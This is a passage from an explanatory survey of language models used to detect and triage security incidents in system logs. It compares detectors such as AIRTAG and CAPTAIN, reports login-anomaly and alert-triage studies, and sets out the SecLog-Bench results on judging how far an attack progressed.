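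Otsu and colleagues deleted the signs, dropped the filter and changed the names in the training data. AIRTAG still had an average AUC of 0.96, so it had learned something else as well. Its AUC fell to 0.80 when the limit on an entry's length rose from 32 to 64 tokens, and to 0.68 on longer entries with little preprocessing. CAPTAIN scored 0.98, 0.96 and 0.93 under the same three conditions.

That last figure somewhat overstates CAPTAIN's performance. When a detector ranked benign entries above malicious ones, the researchers reversed the ranking before they calculated the average. On one recording, this changed CAPTAIN's AUC from 0.25 to 0.75. Without the reversal, its average would be 0.88, and an operator can't know in advance when to reverse a detector. Otsu and colleagues attribute the failure to a large amount of benign activity that occurred only in that recording. So even with a language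 model, a detector can rank unfamiliar benign activity as more suspicious than an attack.

CAPTAIN also uses earlier log entries, but this helped only a little. In a separate test, including one previous entry raised the average AUC from 0.866 to 0.886, and adding more lowered it again.

### Judging logins and alerts

Prompted models have done better on a task closer to everyday security work. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, created 75 login scenarios on a test network, 51 of them anomalous. They compared small language models with Wazuh, a security monitor that uses written rules, and with a statistical detector in the search system OpenSearch. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, did much better than either:

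| Detector | Anomalous scenarios found (of 51) | Borderline anomalies found (of 20) | Normal scenarios flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 16 | 2 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 3 | 0 |

The borderline cases are interesting because a rule with a fixed threshold easily misses them. But the prompt described each scenario and listed seven behavioral cues to consider, so the researchers supplied some of the knowledge. Two false alarms in 24 normal scenarios is also a high rate. At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless logins a day would get more than 800 false alarms, although 24 scenarios are too few for a reliable estimate.

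This is one reason to use language models for alert triage instead of initial detection. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe triage as an analyst checking whether an alert is valid, how severe it is and whether a more experienced colleague should investigate. A language model used for triage reads thousands of alerts instead of millions of events. ProvAgent uses language models to triage alarms from provenance graphs.

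In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate models for different types of threat. A model in the cloud chooses the right specialist model, which runs on the organization's own computers and gives a few short reasons for its decision. The system assigned the correct risk level to 94.2 percent of alerts, and its accuracy was 4.1 percentage points higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

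To create the training examples, a language model wrote 10 to 15 reasons for each classification, and a program kept the three to five that most influenced the predicted label relative to their length. This makes the reasoning quick to produce and read, but an influential reason can be a bad one. In the toy data about address ranges, "the connection came from this range" would influence the label more than anything else.

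General knowledge of attacks also isn't enough for triage. In *SoK: Knowledge is All You Need*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues imagine a detector that has learned the normal sequence ABCD and then receives ABCX, where X sends data to an outside address. An analyst has to know both that stolen data often leaves this way and whether the address belongs to a known attacker or a business partner. A language model may have learned the first fact from public text, but someone has to supply the second, because it changes from week to week and from company to company. Cheng and colleagues designed OmniSec to combine knowledge of attacks, reports about particular attackers and records of normal behavior.

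Text in a log can itself mislead a language model that reads it, because outsiders can influence what some log entries contain.

### Working out how far an attack got

*SecLog-Bench*, published in October 2026, tests whether language models can draw the right conclusion from several logs. It is based on 29 attack scenarios that its creators can run repeatedly on isolated networks. Twenty-five exploit publicly documented vulnerabilities. In one of the others, the attacker moves through a network of 26 machines in ten steps. Each run produces audit logs, application logs and network traffic.

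One example begins with an application log. Someone has sent a web server a request that contains a command to display the list of user accounts, and the server has answered with status 200, its code for success. It would be easy to conclude that the attack worked. But the status only means that the server handled the request, and it would be the same if the server had ignored the command and returned an ordinary page. Two other logs settle the question:

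| Evidence available | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Application log: the request and status 200 | A suspicious request arrived |
| The same, plus an audit record of the command running | The server ran the command |
| Both, plus network traffic with text that looks like account records | The attacker received the result |

The benchmark contains 216 such collections of evidence, called windows. The model must label each window as preparation, execution, result, or "stage unclosed", which means the evidence is insufficient to decide. There are 54 windows for each label, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Two people checked every label and agreed on 92 percent of them before discussing the rest.

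The model must also explain its answer and cite evidence for each claim. The scoring combines precision $P$, which measures how well the evidence supports the claims, with coverage $C$, which measures how many of the important points the explanation includes:

$$\text{reasoning score} = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

GPT-5.4 had a precision of 42.6 percent and a coverage of 77.0 percent, which gives a harmonic mean of 54.9 percent. A separate test counts a whole explanation as reliable if it scores high enough and contains no serious error or invalid citation. Two other language models assessed the explanations, and fixed rules turned their assessments into scores. In a sample of 352 explanations, human reviewers agreed with the reliable-or-not decision 89 percent of the time.

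The researchers ran eight models in May and June 2026:

| Model | Correct labels | Reasoning score | Correct labels with reliable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.4% | 38.7% | 40 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 37.5% | 43.5% | 53 of 81 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 33.8% | 40.0% | 37 of 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.3% | 54.9% | 59 of 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3% | 35.2% | 34 of 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 37.5% | 27 of 57 |
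| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 41.9% | 20 of 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.1% | 41.0% | 27 of 50 |

Different models achieved the best accuracy, 44.44 percent, and the best reasoning score, 54.87 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the most correct labels, but its reasoning was unreliable for more than half of them. In one window, the server started new processes after a malicious request. Claude correctly chose "execution" but treated the new processes as direct evidence that the attacker's commands had run, although no such commands were visible. None of its 26 correct "execution" answers had reliable reasoning.

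GPT-5.4 also gave wrong labels with reasoning that passed the test, in 75 of its 144 errors. It may have described the evidence well and then misjudged which stage the evidence supported, but this also suggests that the reasoning score measures understanding imperfectly. One of the two assessors was GPT-5.4-mini, which is closely related to the model with the best reasoning score. The assessors were not told which model had written each explanation, but they could still have given higher scores to a familiar style.

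The models' most common mistake was missing the result of an attack. On average, they identified only about a quarter of the "result" windows, even though the consequences were visible. Every model also assigned a definite stage to at least half of the windows that had too little evidence to determine one.

GPT-5.4's accuracy depended heavily on how the evidence was arranged. On a subset of 96 windows, it was right 27 percent of the time with the full logs, 29 percent with a shorter selection in a flat list, and 50 percent when the same selection showed which records belonged together. That last arrangement gave 33 percent on the whole benchmark, so the subset may have been easier, but the comparison within the subset is fair. A model that fully understood the records should depend less on a program to connect them.

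These eight models were available in mid-2026 and are well behind the strongest public models of December 2026, which include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Their scores may therefore greatly underestimate what newer models can do. The benchmark also covers only windows that belong to an attack, so it doesn't test whether a model can find an attack among millions of harmless events or how many false alarms it would raise.

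### Knowledge or more correlations

Language models may do better than older detectors because they capture what commands and messages mean, or because they have learned many more correlations. These explanations overlap, since a language model learns meanings from correlations in text. Some correlations are much more stable than others, though. For example, "Accepted password" correlates with successful logins because a programmer wrote the message to report them, while an address range may correlate with attacks only because one group of attackers rented servers there.

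The login scenarios support the first view, because a small model recognized borderline cases without training on labeled examples from that network. The gain on BGL from replacing numbers with sentences also supports it. AIRTAG's leftover labels and shared names support the second view, as does the small contribution of the language model's own verdicts in LogSemFuse. The public logs in these studies may also have been in the language models' training data, as Jabri and colleagues acknowledge. On this evidence, language models contribute some real knowledge of messages, but high scores on the old public logs are weak evidence of how much.

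As with the system-call patterns, researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the wording and the effect of events independently:

| Test | If the model uses what events mean | If it relies on familiar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a message that reports the same event | Same answer | The answer may change |
| Change a success to a refusal in otherwise identical logs | The answer changes when the outcome matters | The answer may stay the same |
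| Remove the only record of the result | "Insufficient evidence" | It may still report a result |
| Invent a program and supply its manual | It can apply the manual | It does little better than guessing |

A model could pass the second test by learning the word "refused", so no single row is decisive. The test with the invented program is probably the hardest to pass with a shortcut, because the model can't have seen the program's name or messages before.

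SecLog-Bench's scenarios could provide suitable pairs. Researchers could send the request for the list of accounts to a vulnerable server and then to a repaired one that returns an ordinary page. The application log could show the same request and status 200 both times, and only the audit log and the network traffic would differ. A model that answered "result" for both servers would be responding to the request instead of to what happened.
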